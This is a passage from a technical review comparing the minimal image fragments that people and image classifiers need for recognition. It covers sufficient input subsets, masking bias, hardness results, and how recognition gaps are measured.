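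At the end of each block, after patients had seen the minimal images and the whole objects, the researchers showed them the same sub-minimal images again. Recognition rose by 78 percentage points, to almost the level for minimal images. The patients may have begun to see a horse, for example, in the blur, or they may just have remembered that this particular grey pattern belonged with the picture of the horse. Showing them a sub-minimal image taken from a different horse would help to distinguish these explanations.

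### A fact about viewing or about concepts

These explanations are mostly compatible. A missing relation could be what a top-down check fails to find, and eye movements could help supply the details the check needs. The main disagreement is over how much each contributes to the sudden failure.

The original experiment let people view both kinds of image freely and without a time limit, so eye movements and viewing time cannot explain the whole drop. Something in the images had to make the difference, and the edited sketches and recoloured pixels suggest that it is often one specific part or relation. Of the possible explanations, this one is the most relevant to concepts because it concerns what people expect a tie or a horse's head to look like.

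However, viewing conditions affect where the drop occurs. The exact size of a minimal image therefore depends partly on how people view it, and a model that needs a slightly larger or smaller crop does not necessarily have a different concept. A better test would be to remove the bend in the tie and see whether the model's score also falls.

If the patients did learn to see the objects in the sub-minimal images, the drop also depends on whether people already have the right object in mind. A minimal image would then show the least people need to see before they think of a horse unprompted, and they could confirm that something is a horse from less. A classifier is always given the categories, because it scores the same fixed list every time. Its closest human counterpart may be someone who has seen that list before looking at the crop. The observers in the original experiment had not seen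 such a list.

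## Finding the smallest input that suffices for a model

Unlike people, image classifiers normally keep no memory of earlier inputs, so an experimenter can test one on hundreds of thousands of versions of the same photograph. That is still a tiny share of the possible versions. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and if each can be visible or hidden, there are 2^50,176 possible fragments. No practical method can test them all, so the fragment a method returns depends on how it searches as well as on the model.

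### Hiding one pixel at a time

The sufficient input subsets method (SIS), which Carter and colleagues published in 2019, needs only a model's scores and therefore works on any classifier. The input has p features, which can be pixels, words or the letters of a DNA sequence. The aim is to find a collection of fragments, with no features in common, that meets three criteria:

1. Every fragment S in the collection is sufficient: f(x_S) ≥ τ.
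2. No smaller part of a fragment is sufficient.
3. The features R that lie outside all the fragments are not sufficient together: f(x_R) < τ.

Testing every combination is out of the question, so Carter and colleagues approximate the criteria with three procedures.

1. BackSelect ranks the features. It starts with the whole input, tries hiding each visible feature in turn, and permanently hides the one whose loss leaves the highest score. It repeats this until nothing is visible.
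2. FindSIS builds a fragment. It starts with everything masked and restores the features in reverse order, beginning with the last one that BackSelect hid. It stops as soon as the score reaches τ.
3. SIScollection masks the new fragment and runs the other two procedures on what is left. It stops when the remaining features no longer reach τ.

BackSelect continues after the score drops below τ because the score can rise above it again. Carter and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 9, with τ at 0.7. If the search had stopped at the first dip, it would have returned a large fragment that scored 0.700. By continuing, it found a much smaller one that scored 0.704.

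The first round of BackSelect takes p runs of the model, the next takes p − 1, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2. Finding k fragments therefore takes O(p²k) runs. For a digit of 28 × 28 pixels, finding one fragment takes about 308,000 runs. Computers can carry out the runs within a round in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### A worked example

For example, an image has five pixels, a to e, and the threshold for the model's score is 0.8. The score is 0.95 if a and b are both visible. If not, it is 0.9 if c and d are both visible and 0.2 otherwise. The table shows the score that would result from hiding each pixel. In this example, BackSelect breaks ties by taking the first pixel in alphabetical order.

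| Visible pixels | Hide a | Hide b | Hide c | Hide d | Hide e | BackSelect hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d e | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | c |
| a b d e | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | d |
| a b e | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.95 | e |
| a b | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | – | – | a |
| b | – | 0.20 | – | – | – | b |

FindSIS now works backwards. Restoring b gives a score of 0.2, and adding a raises it to 0.95, so the first fragment is {a,b}. SIScollection masks both pixels and checks the other three, which still score 0.9. In the second search, hiding e does not lower the score, but hiding c or d would lower it to 0.2, so the second fragment is {c,d}. Only e remains, and it scores 0.2, so the method stops. Breaking the ties differently would give the same two fragments.

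Suppose a person recognises the object from {c,d} but not from {a,b}. The person's fragment has a Dice coefficient of 0 with the model's first fragment, {a,b}, and 1 with its second, {c,d}. The model also recognises the object from {c,d}, so the two differ only over {a,b}. An experimenter who compared only the model's first fragment with the person's would wrongly conclude that they rely on entirely different evidence. Raising the threshold to 0.92 would hide the agreement, because the method would then stop after {a,b}.

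Published studies often report a single fragment per picture. Carter and colleagues did so in their later work on overinterpretation, for small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Kelly and colleagues compare only the highest-ranked fragment from each model, although their program can find several.

The example also shows why SIS works backwards. A search that started from a blank image and repeatedly added the best pixel would have no basis for its first choice, since every pixel scores 0.2 on its own.

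### What the method guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions. The first is that masking any one further feature makes a fragment insufficient. This holds because BackSelect has already tried each of those removals, and even the best of them failed. The second is that the fragment is the smallest sufficient one among those that BackSelect passed through.

A smaller sufficient fragment may still exist elsewhere. If the example were changed so that e alone scored 0.85 whenever neither pair was complete, BackSelect would still hide e before a and b, because a and b together score higher. It would return {a,b} first, then {c,d}, and the smallest fragment, {e}, last.

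The second proposition is that the score falls below τ once all the returned fragments are masked, unless they cover the whole input. The decision therefore depends on at least some features in the collection, but the collection may not contain every sufficient fragment. If b and c together were also enough, SIS would miss that pair because it masks b along with a. Masking more features can also raise the score, so some of the remaining features could be sufficient even when all of them together are not.

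### Larger photographs

The number of times SIS must run the model grows with the square of the number of pixels. SIS takes 30 to 60 seconds on a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 32 × 32 pixels. A photograph of 299 × 299 pixels would need about 4 billion runs.

Carter and colleagues therefore developed Batched Gradient SIS for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The method calculates a gradient, which estimates how slightly fading each pixel would change the score, without testing the pixels one by one. It then hides the 100 pixels whose fading would raise the score most or lower it least, and recalculates the gradient. A 299 × 299 pixel photograph takes about 900 of these steps, and a batch of 32 photographs took one to two minutes.

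With this shortcut, the fragments may be larger than necessary, and the guarantee about masking one further pixel no longer holds. A gradient measures the effect of fading a pixel slightly, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing it, and hiding 100 pixels together ignores how they interact. The method still checks the final score, so every fragment it returns is sufficient.

With a threshold of 0.9, the average fragment for Inception v3, a convolutional network, covered 9.1% of the photograph. Category averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds.

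These sizes also depend on how a network's scores relate to its accuracy. Carter and colleagues recalibrated several CIFAR-10 networks so that their confidence better matched how often they were right. For one network, VGG16, the number of test images that reached a score of 0.99 fell from 9,048 to 23, and the average fragment grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image. The two averages come from very different sets of images, but they show that a threshold of 0.99 can be much harder for one network to reach than for another.

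### Different searches, different fragments

Even on the same network, a small change in the search can move the fragments. For one CIFAR-10 network, ResNet20, the pixels that BackSelect removed last clustered along the bottom edge of the photographs. Carter and colleagues suspected that the fixed rule for breaking ties caused this. When they broke ties at random, the pixels clustered nearer the centre. Batched Gradient SIS produced fragments concentrated at the edges. A map of the pixels a model relies on can therefore depend heavily on the search, even for the same kind of network and the same collection of photographs.

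Kelly and colleagues instead use a program called ReX, which divides a photograph into four parts and tests the model on every combination of covered and uncovered parts. It then divides the parts in the successful combinations further and tests again. ReX scores each pixel by its influence on the classification, and the researchers call this score responsibility. After 20 rounds with different random divisions, ReX ranks the pixels by responsibility and uncovers them in that order until the model's original top category returns.

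Kelly and colleagues applied ReX to 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average fragment ranged from about 5% to 25% of the photograph, depending on the network. They also took the most accurate network of each of five designs and compared the fragments from photographs that all five classified correctly. The average Dice coefficients between pairs of networks ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. This overlap is low, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how much the fragments from two ReX searches of the same network, with different random divisions, would overlap.

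For Inception v3, ReX needed 24% of the photograph on average, against 9% for Batched Gradient SIS, even though ReX only has to preserve the top category and SIS had to keep the score above 0.9. Part of the difference may come from the photographs, because SIS can only run on those the network already classifies with high confidence. ReX also builds its ranking from blocks, which probably keeps neighbouring pixels together and makes the fragments larger.

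The studies also disagree about fragment size for misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found that wrongly classified CIFAR-10 images had smaller fragments than correctly classified ones. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where fragments were about 2.6 percentage points larger for wrong answers. The different rules for sufficiency could explain this. A network that gives two categories similar scores may need more pixels to keep the same one on top. Whatever the cause, researchers should compare fragment sizes only between models searched in the same way.

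### What stands in for the missing pixels

A search also needs values to replace the hidden pixels. Carter and colleagues preferred each feature's average value in the data. Random values drawn from the data changed the scores by about as much, but zeros changed them more, which suggests that zeros are less neutral. Zero can also be the average, because many programs shift pixel values so that they average zero before passing them to the network. A zero then stands for the average colour, often a grey. For handwritten digits without this shift, zero is the black background, so masking part of a stroke erases it.

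Whether a fragment is sufficient can depend on how the rest of the input is masked. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, tested SIS fragments of handwritten digits. They found that 98% of the fragments remained sufficient after small changes to the hidden pixels, but only 46% did when all the hidden pixels were set to zero.

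Blurring seems to disrupt an image less than a block of grey does, but it also leaves much of the information in place. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a network may still rely heavily on a region that blurring hardly affects. They also discuss filling the gap with a program that generates realistic images. If the mask covers a dog's snout, such a program may redraw the snout.

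The most serious objection is still that masked photographs are unfamiliar to the network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that masking makes networks less accurate and also biases them toward certain classes, which they call missingness bias. When they blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, a convolutional network, ResNet-50, increasingly classified the photographs as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". It classified a partly masked flatworm as "crossword puzzle", because the grid of black squares had itself become evidence for that class. Once the mask covered a quarter of the photograph, most of the network's predictions had little to do with what the photograph showed.

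The colour of the mask matters too. Jain and colleagues used LIME, which scores regions of an image by masking different combinations of them, with eight mask colours. For ResNet-50, the regions picked out with one colour agreed with those picked out with another hardly more than random selections would.

Missingness bias could make the fragments found by a search too large or too small. The search has to keep extra bicycle pixels to compensate if the mask pushes the score towards "maze", and it may keep too few if the mask happens to suggest the right category.

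There is good evidence that SIS fragments are not just a product of the mask. Carter and colleagues compared photographs reduced to a random 10% of their pixels with photographs reduced to the 10% their search kept longest. ResNet-50 classified 0.3% of the random versions correctly and 45% of the selected ones, and Inception v3 classified 0.8% and 74%. The mask covered the same share of the photograph each time, so the difference in accuracy came from which pixels were kept.

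Carter and colleagues also trained new networks entirely on masked images, so that the masked test images would resemble the training data. Networks trained and tested on the selected 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image reached 92% to 95% accuracy, about as high as with whole images, while networks trained on a random 5% reached only 50% to 54%. This answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs, but the positions of the selected pixels could themselves reveal the category, because they were chosen using a network that processed the whole image. Balasubramanian and Feizi show that the shape of a mask can leak information in this way. The advantage of selected pixels over random ones was smaller on ImageNet, where Inception v3 reached 71% when trained on the selected 10% and 65% when trained on a random 10%.

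### Ways to reduce missingness bias

With a vision transformer, an experimenter can delete some of the patches and run the network on the rest, so the removed pixels need no stand-in. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer treated this way often kept its original answer, and that when the answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. The drawback is that the smallest unit becomes a patch of, say, 16 × 16 pixels. However, the search also takes much less computation, because a 224 × 224 photograph has only 196 such patches and the original BackSelect would need only about 19,000 runs.

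Convolutional networks cannot skip part of an image so easily, but Balasubramanian and Feizi came close with layer masking. At every layer, the technique fills a narrow band just beyond the visible region with the average of neighbouring values, so that the mask doesn't create a false edge. It also keeps the rest of the hidden region from influencing the result. With half of the patches missing, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They also found that grey masks did less damage than black ones. Surprisingly, masking random patches did more damage than masking the most important regions first, probably because scattered squares look more like a maze. Pixel searches often leave scattered fragments too, so the same problem may affect them.

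Another remedy is to train the network on masked images. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed, and it then changed its answers far less often. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also recommends training on such inputs, but acknowledges that chance differences between training runs may still affect the explanations. For a comparison with people, the larger difficulty is that retraining produces a different network, whose fragments may differ from those of the original.

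Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that researchers have overestimated how deep the problem goes. In one of their examples, a network correctly labelled a brain scan "tumour" but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They leave the network unchanged and replace its output scores z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that answers on masked images match the network's answers on the originals as closely as possible. On medical data, this simple correction often did as well as retraining or redesigning the network.

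The correction has limits for fragment searches. It cannot recover details that the network missed, because it uses only the network's scores. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it would have to fit about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that too many parameters can make a correction overfit. They tested it on images with up to 15/16 (about 94%) of the patches masked, whereas typical SIS fragments on CIFAR-10 hide more than 95% of the image.

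### Crops or scattered pixels

Cropping and enlarging the image, as in the human search, also avoids the need to replace removed pixels with a stand-in. An enlarged crop may be more like a network's training images than a few pixels on a grey background are, because researchers often train networks on enlarged random crops, as Jain and colleagues did. But enlargement changes the object's apparent size and sharpness, and most training crops are much larger than a minimal image.

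Crops are far easier to search than sets of pixels. A 224 × 224 photograph contains about 3.8 million square crops of all sizes and positions. A computer could test every one, and a coarser grid needs far fewer tests, as in the exhaustive search by Srivastava and colleagues. An experimenter can then be certain of having found the smallest sufficient crop on that grid, which no pixel search can guarantee.

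The drawback of square crops, as in the human search, is that they include whatever lies between the important parts. If a network needs only one pixel from each wheel of a bicycle, a pixel search would return two pixels, but the smallest sufficient crop would contain most of the bicycle. The network would then appear to need about as much of the image as a person does.

Crops are a sensible starting point for a comparison with human minimal images, because people and the network face the same restrictions. The experimenter can then run SIS inside the crop, starting BackSelect from the human minimal image instead of the whole photograph. This would show whether the network depends on most of what people saw or on only a few pixels of it.

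### Why no fast method can promise the smallest fragment

Finding the smallest sufficient fragment is computationally hard. The relevant results use the term "NP-complete" for problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, but for which no known method is fast in every case. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no such method exists.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied models with yes-or-no inputs. They used the strict definition of sufficiency, which lets the hidden features take any values. They asked how hard it is to determine whether a sufficient fragment with at most a given number of features exists. For a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, a computer can answer quickly. For decision trees, the problem is NP-complete. For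 neural networks with several layers, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe to be harder still. Even checking one proposed fragment is hard for these networks, because the hidden features can take so many combinations of values.

With a fixed mask, checking whether a fragment suffices takes a single run of the model. But Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient fragment is still NP-complete for neural networks. They also showed that, for an input with n features and any small positive number ε, it is NP-hard to guarantee a fragment within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size. The whole input is at most n times larger than the smallest fragment, so if P ≠ NP, a fast method can guarantee little improvement over returning the whole input. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, reached a related conclusion for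 decision trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

These results concern the worst case, and ordinary photographs may be easier. They also concern finding the smallest sufficient fragment. SIS can efficiently find a fragment that would become insufficient if any single feature were removed, because that is a much weaker requirement.

*MiSS* (2026) tries to find sufficient fragments that are closer to truly minimal for point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. It groups the points into larger pieces, uses a logic solver to propose combinations, and tests each one on the model. To rule out many combinations at once, it assumes that adding pieces to a sufficient fragment never makes it insufficient. The handwritten 9, whose score fell and then recovered as pixels were removed, shows that this assumption can fail for images.

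To compare a model with people, researchers can test whether a known human fragment suffices for the model, which takes only one run with each mask. If they instead search for the model's smallest fragment, they can't be sure that they have found it, or that they haven't missed a fragment that people would recognise.

### Networks trained to point out their evidence

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to select its own fragment. Their method, sufficient subset training, gives the network a second output that scores every pixel between 0 and 1. The pixels that score at least 0.5 form the fragment. During training, the network processes each image twice, first whole and then with everything outside the fragment altered. Training rewards a correct answer, the same answer on the altered image, and a small fragment.

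The trained network produces a fragment almost instantly, whereas SIS took over four minutes per ImageNet photograph in the same study. But accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet and about 2 on CIFAR-10. The network also has to learn to produce sufficient fragments, and it does not always succeed. On ImageNet, 81% of its fragments passed the researchers' test, compared with 77% for SIS.

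The fragments' size depended heavily on what happened to the other pixels during training. For handwritten digits, the average fragment covered 23.7% of the image when the other pixels became zero, 1.4% when they could change slightly, and 0.7%, or about five pixels, when they took random values. In the 1.4% case, most of the digit was still visible because the other pixels changed only slightly, so the fragment was never shown alone. Only the version with zeros resembles the human experiment.

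The same network selects and interprets the pixels in the five-pixel fragments, so training could lead it to use the pixels' positions as a private code for each digit. A person's failure to recognise such a fragment would then be weak evidence about how an ordinary network recognises a digit.

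## Comparing the size of the drop in people and models

In the first comparison of people and models, Ullman and colleagues tested computer models only on minimal and sub-minimal images that they had found with people. Recognition fell much less from the minimal to the sub-minimal images in the models than in people. Later researchers searched for crops using the networks' own scores and found drops about as steep as the human ones, or steeper.

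### Giving the human fragments to models

Ullman and colleagues tested five types of model. One, HMAX, is a layered program based on the brain's visual pathway. The Weizmann Institute's *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project* page describes the other four as among the top performers in standard evaluations. Of these, the deformable part model looks for an object's parts in a flexible arrangement. Another model counts edge directions in each region of the picture. The third, a bag-of-words model, records which small features occur, with little regard to where, and the fourth is a deep convolutional network. Each model learned from pictures of whole objects and then scored new images for one category at a time, such as "horse" or "not horse".

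The researchers measured accuracy by average precision. To calculate it for horses, they ranked all the test images by the model's "horse" score. For each image of a horse, they calculated the share of images up to and including that one that showed horses, then averaged these shares. If the test contained two horses, ranked first and fourth, the result would be (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. The models averaged 0.84 on whole objects but only 0.07 on minimal images.

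A model's score has no natural point at which it counts as recognition, so Ullman and colleagues set one to match the human rate:

1. Take the minimal images of one class and find the average rate at which people recognise them, for example 80%.
2. Set the model's acceptance threshold so that it also accepts 80% of these images.
3. Apply the same threshold to the sub-minimal images. The model's gap is 0.80 minus the share that it accepts.

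The average gap was 0.14 for the models and 0.71 for people on the same crops. A model would have a gap of 0.14 if it still accepted 66% of the sub-minimal images. The models' results also varied much more, with a spread of 0.24 around the average, compared with 0.05 for people.

The gap of 0.14 is hard to interpret because the models recognised the minimal images poorly. A model with an average precision of 0.07 can accept 80% of them only if its threshold is so low that many pictures of other things would probably pass too. A model that gave every crop a random score would accept about 80% of both the minimal and the sub-minimal images, so its gap would be about zero. A small gap can therefore mean either that recognition declines gradually or that the model did not recognise the minimal images.

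Ullman and colleagues addressed this by training the models on image patches similar to the minimal images. Average precision on minimal images rose to 0.74, but the gap rose only to 0.20. This is better evidence of a difference between people and models, because the models could now recognise many of the minimal images and still accepted most of the reduced versions. However, the models had an easier task than people, since they only had to accept or reject a single category. A blurred crop could easily look more like a horse than a random patch does, yet show too little for anyone to think of the word "horse".

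From these tests, Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lack and that are "critical for recognition".

### Searching with the network's own scores

Funke and colleagues objected that the experiment had tested both people and models on fragments chosen for people. They repeated the search with BagNet-33, a convolutional network that bases its answer on regions of 33 × 33 pixels and can therefore handle very small crops, which standard networks are not designed for.

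The search started with a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. If the network gave the correct category a probability of at least 0.5, the program made reduced versions like those in the human experiment. It kept the version with the highest probability and repeated the process until every reduced version scored below 0.5. The gap was the difference in probability between the last version that scored at least 0.5 and the best of its reduced versions.

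For the picture of the glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step. The average drop was 0.99 on the pictures from the 2016 experiment, and it was also large on pictures from ImageNet. As in the human search, the rules did not require such a large drop.

The 0.99 comes from very few of the original pictures. Funke and colleagues had to leave out the eye because ImageNet has no suitable category for it. Of the other nine pictures, BagNet-33 recognised only three with a probability of at least 0.5, even when it received the whole image. It reached that threshold for about 60% of the 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The researchers also had to decide which ImageNet categories counted as correct. For the bicycle, they added the probabilities for tandem, mountain bike, tricycle, moped and rickshaw. Treating such categories separately made little difference to the gap, and neither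 did testing every possible crop position instead of only the four corners.

Two features of the method probably made the drop steeper. First, the model search always followed the highest-scoring crop, whereas the human search followed every crop that passed. Many crops scored so close to 1 that the researchers had to rank them on another scale. Second, the program enlarged any reduced version smaller than 33 pixels to that size, so the enlargement could have caused some of the failures there.

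Funke and colleagues conclude that networks, like people, can be very sensitive to small changes in a crop, but that the crops differ between the two. They also reject the word "critical". Srivastava and colleagues had found crops on which a network's answer changed abruptly while people's recognition hardly changed. By the reasoning of the 2016 study, this would mean that people lack features critical for recognition, which Funke and colleagues consider an obvious overreach.

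Their objection to "critical" is convincing, since networks recognise many ordinary photographs without failing where people fail. Their experiment also shows that a steep drop does not require the top-down checking that Ullman and colleagues proposed for people, because BagNet-33 processes each crop in a single pass. People may still check their guesses, but their steep drop alone does not show that they do.

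But Funke and colleagues did not test BagNet-33 on the human crops, so their result does not challenge part of the 2016 finding. The models of that time were poor at recognising human minimal images, and even after training on patches they did not fail at the same reductions as people. This is evidence that the models relied on different details from people, but not that their recognition was generally more gradual.

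### Both results from one design

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, measured both kinds of drop with networks of a single design. They used greyscale photographs of 32 × 32 pixels from ten categories, including aeroplanes, birds, frogs and trees. They trained 16 networks, one for each patch size from 32 × 32 down to 2 × 2. Each network scores every patch of its size in a photograph and classifies the photograph by the patch with the highest score.

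The researchers had first tried a standard set of ten categories, which includes both cars and trucks. With small patches, the networks often used only one label for two similar categories, presumably because a wheel looks much the same on a car and a truck. The researchers therefore replaced several categories with less similar ones.

They defined a computational minimal image as a patch for which the model's confidence in the correct category is above 0.5, but is not above 0.5 for any of the nine patches inside it whose sides are two pixels shorter. A photograph contained 51.5 of these on average, or 20.6 after the researchers excluded patches shifted by a single pixel. The human search had found 15.1 minimal images per picture. The model's confidence fell by 0.64 on average from each computational minimal image to the best of its nine smaller versions.

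Fonaryov and Lindenbaum then tested the minimal images of the aeroplane and the eagle from the human experiment. The average drop was only 0.11, and the largest was 0.3. Networks of the same design thus showed a steep drop on patches chosen using their own scores but a shallow one on patches chosen by people, which supports Funke and colleagues' argument.

The two figures are not strictly comparable. For the human images, the researchers took the best of 49 reduced versions, and having more versions makes it more likely that one scores almost as well as the original. They also tested only two pictures and estimated the positions of the human crops by eye from the published paper. The 0.64 reflects differences between networks as well as patch sizes, because each patch size has its own separately trained network. Reducing the width by two pixels also removes a larger share of a small patch,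 with 56% of the area lost from 6 to 4 pixels compared with 31% from 12 to 10.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum suggest that the number of possible answers explains the difference. The networks choose between ten categories, while the people in the original experiment could have named anything. People therefore need a more detailed crop, which usually still has enough detail after trimming to tell an aeroplane from a frog. Consistent with this explanation, people usually cannot recognise the networks' minimal patches, which are smaller. The same reasoning applies to the 2016 models, which only had to accept or reject one category. An experimenter could test the explanation by giving people the list of ten categories before they see the crops. If it is right, people should then recognise many of the sub-minimal images, and their gap should shrink.

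### What each gap measures

The published gaps range from 0.11 to 0.99, but they measure different things:

| Observer and fragments | What falls | Reduced version | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all their minimal images | Share of observers | Worst of five | 0.57 |
| People, selected pairs | Share of observers | One named by fewer than 20% | 0.71 |
| Models of 2016, the same pairs | Share of images accepted | Same as for people | 0.14 |
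| Models of 2016 after training on patches | Share of images accepted | Same as for people | 0.20 |
| BagNet-33, its own crops (Funke and colleagues) | Confidence | Best | 0.99 |
| Patch networks, their own patches (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum) | Confidence | Best of nine | 0.64 |
| Patch networks, human minimal images (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum) | Confidence | Best of 49 | 0.11 |

The human figure of 0.71 is high partly because of how Ullman and colleagues chose the pairs. They told Funke and colleagues that it covers only pairs in which more than 65% of people recognised the minimal image and fewer than 20% recognised the sub-minimal one. The gap in every such pair must lie between 0.45 and 1, and 0.71 is close to the middle of that range. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how far recognition usually falls.

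Choosing clear-cut pairs is reasonable when the aim is to see whether a model reproduces a large human drop. But the comparison with 0.71 is flawed because the researchers selected the pairs using the human answers and not the models' scores. Even a second group of people would probably show a smaller drop on these pairs than the first. A better benchmark is the gap of 0.56 that Gruber and colleagues found when they tested new people on such pairs, which is still far more than 0.14.

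The gap depends just as much on which reduced version is used. Suppose 80% of people recognise a minimal image, and its five reduced versions have recognition rates of 45%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The gap is 0.70 with the worst-recognised version, 0.51 with the average of all five, and 0.35 with the best-recognised version. Ullman and colleagues used the worst version for their 0.57. Funke and colleagues used the best, which gives the smallest gap, so the 0.99 for BagNet-33 is more striking. Srivastava and colleagues similarly distinguish crops where at least one slight change flips the network's answer from crops where every slight change does.

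Confidence also depends on how a network converts its evidence into probabilities. In a network with two categories, if the correct one has probability p, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). If the log-odds are 2 for a crop and −2 for its reduced version, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the gap is 0.76. Doubling all the log-odds increases the gap to 0.96, and halving them reduces it to 0.46, but neither changes the network's answers. Many networks are overconfident, as Funke and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the 0.99 may reflect the scale of the scores. The matched thresholds of 2016 avoid this problem because they depend only on how the model ranks the images.

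Mixing the two methods can also limit how large a drop is possible. For video clips, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues matched the threshold to the human rate but then measured the fall in confidence, and for one action the matched threshold was only 0.15. A clip that starts at a confidence of 0.15 can lose at most 0.15, even if the model fails completely on the reduced version.

### Many observers or one network

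A recognition rate and a confidence score can also fall at different rates as a patch shrinks, because the recognition rate falls steeply only if most people fail at the same step. A single network's confidence can fall steeply because it does not depend on agreement between observers.

In a shorter version of their paper, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum show how much an average can smooth out sharp drops. When they measured the share of photographs in a category that the networks classified correctly, accuracy declined fairly smoothly with patch size. The largest fall from one size to the next was 0.26 for colour photographs and 0.45 for greyscale ones. When they tracked confidence on each photograph, the largest fall averaged 0.61 for colour and 0.62 for greyscale. Confidence fell sharply for most photographs, but at different patch sizes, so the drops were hidden in the averages.

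The models' category accuracy averages over photographs, while the human recognition rate averages over people who all look at the same crop. A closer match to the human rate would be the share of networks that label a single crop correctly, using networks with the same design and training data but different random starts. If they all failed at the same step, the drop would be a property of the design and the data. If they failed at different steps, the share would decline gradually even though each network's confidence dropped sharply.

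Funke and colleagues calculated their gap from a single network, so it is unclear whether replicates of BagNet-33 would fail on the same crops. Testing many networks is practical. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people and 1,038 networks an object recognition task with fragmented pictures.

### How much of the drop is chance

About 24 people saw each patch in the human experiment, so every recognition rate is uncertain. The search also tends to select lucky results, because it records a patch as a minimal image only when it reaches 50% recognition and all five reduced versions fall below that.

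Suppose that a patch and its five reduced versions are all equally easy to recognise, with a true rate of 50%. With 24 observers each, the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/24), or about 0.10. By luck alone, the patch will sometimes reach 50% while all five reduced versions miss it. The binomial distribution gives the following results:

- This happens to about 1 in 130 such patches.
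- When it does, the patch has an average measured rate of 57%, and the lowest of its reduced versions has an average of 33%.
- The apparent largest drop is therefore about 0.24, although the true drop is zero. Measured to the best reduced version, it is about 0.12.

Ullman and colleagues reported an average of 0.57, more than twice the 0.24 that chance would produce here. Chance is an even less likely explanation for the pairs they used to test the models. If two images both had a true rate of 50%, the first would exceed 65% and the second would fall below 20% only about once in 17,000 pairs.

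Selecting the lowest rate can still exaggerate a real drop. If the true rate is 80% for a patch and 30% for each of its five reduced versions, the lowest of the five measured rates will average about 19%. A true drop of 0.50 would then look like 0.61. The exaggeration is smaller when one version really is much harder than the others, because that version will usually have the lowest measured rate despite the noise. This effect probably accounts for some of the 0.57 drop, but most of the drop must be real.

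Other measures have the same weakness. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues also report an average reduction rate, which includes only the reductions that made recognition worse. If people recognised each of two clips half the time, and 24 observers saw each clip, this measure would average about 0.13 by chance alone.

Researchers can remove the bias by using one group's answers to choose each minimal image and one of its reduced versions, then calculating the drop only from the answers of a new group. A drop that arose by luck in the first group will disappear on average in the second. For a single pair with recognition rates near 80% and 24%, the 95% margin of error on the drop is about 0.23 with 24 new observers per image and 0.11 with 100. An average over many pairs needs fewer observers per pair.

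In a partial retest by Benoni and colleagues, recognition of minimal images was lower in the laboratory than online, while recognition of slightly larger patches was almost unchanged. Selection could explain this pattern, but so could the move from the website to the laboratory. The test did not include sub-minimal images, so it cannot show how much the gap between minimal and sub-minimal images would shrink on retesting.

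A network normally gives the same score each time it receives the same crop, so repeating the test on it adds nothing. But the search may still select crops on which that network happens to score unusually high. An experimenter can therefore find the minimal crops with one network and measure the drop with replicates that played no part in the search, which are the equivalent of new observers.

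## Exchanging the fragments between people and models

In 2016, Ullman and colleagues ran half of an exchange test by giving human minimal images to computer models. Later researchers ran the other half by showing people the fragments that suffice for a network, first as crops and then as scattered pixels.

### Crops that change a network's answer

Srivastava and colleagues chose a crop size and ran a network on every square crop of that size in a photograph, rather than cutting the picture down step by step. They recorded whether each answer was right, then compared each crop with slightly altered versions. If a tiny change turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, they called the crop a fragile recognition image.

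The change is a one-pixel shift of the crop or a shrink that takes two pixels off its side. The loose definition requires at least one such change to flip the result, while the strict definition requires all of them to. A crop that is fragile to every shrink is the closest equivalent of a human minimal image, because all the slightly smaller crops inside it fail.

The equivalence is imperfect. The change corrected the network's wrong answers about as often as it made right answers wrong, so roughly half of all fragile images were not sufficient for the network before the change. The changes are also much smaller than the 20% reductions in the human search. In a photograph 375 pixels high, a crop one fifth of that height is 75 pixels across, so the shrink removes less than 3% of its width.

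Srivastava and colleagues searched 500 ImageNet photographs with three convolutional networks. The search took about five minutes per photograph on eight graphics processors. They counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the network's top five. The most fragile network was a ResNet. Of the crops one fifth as tall as the photograph, nearly 8% were fragile under the loose definition and about 0.4% were fragile to every shrink. Even of the crops four fifths as tall, almost 2% were fragile under the loose definition.

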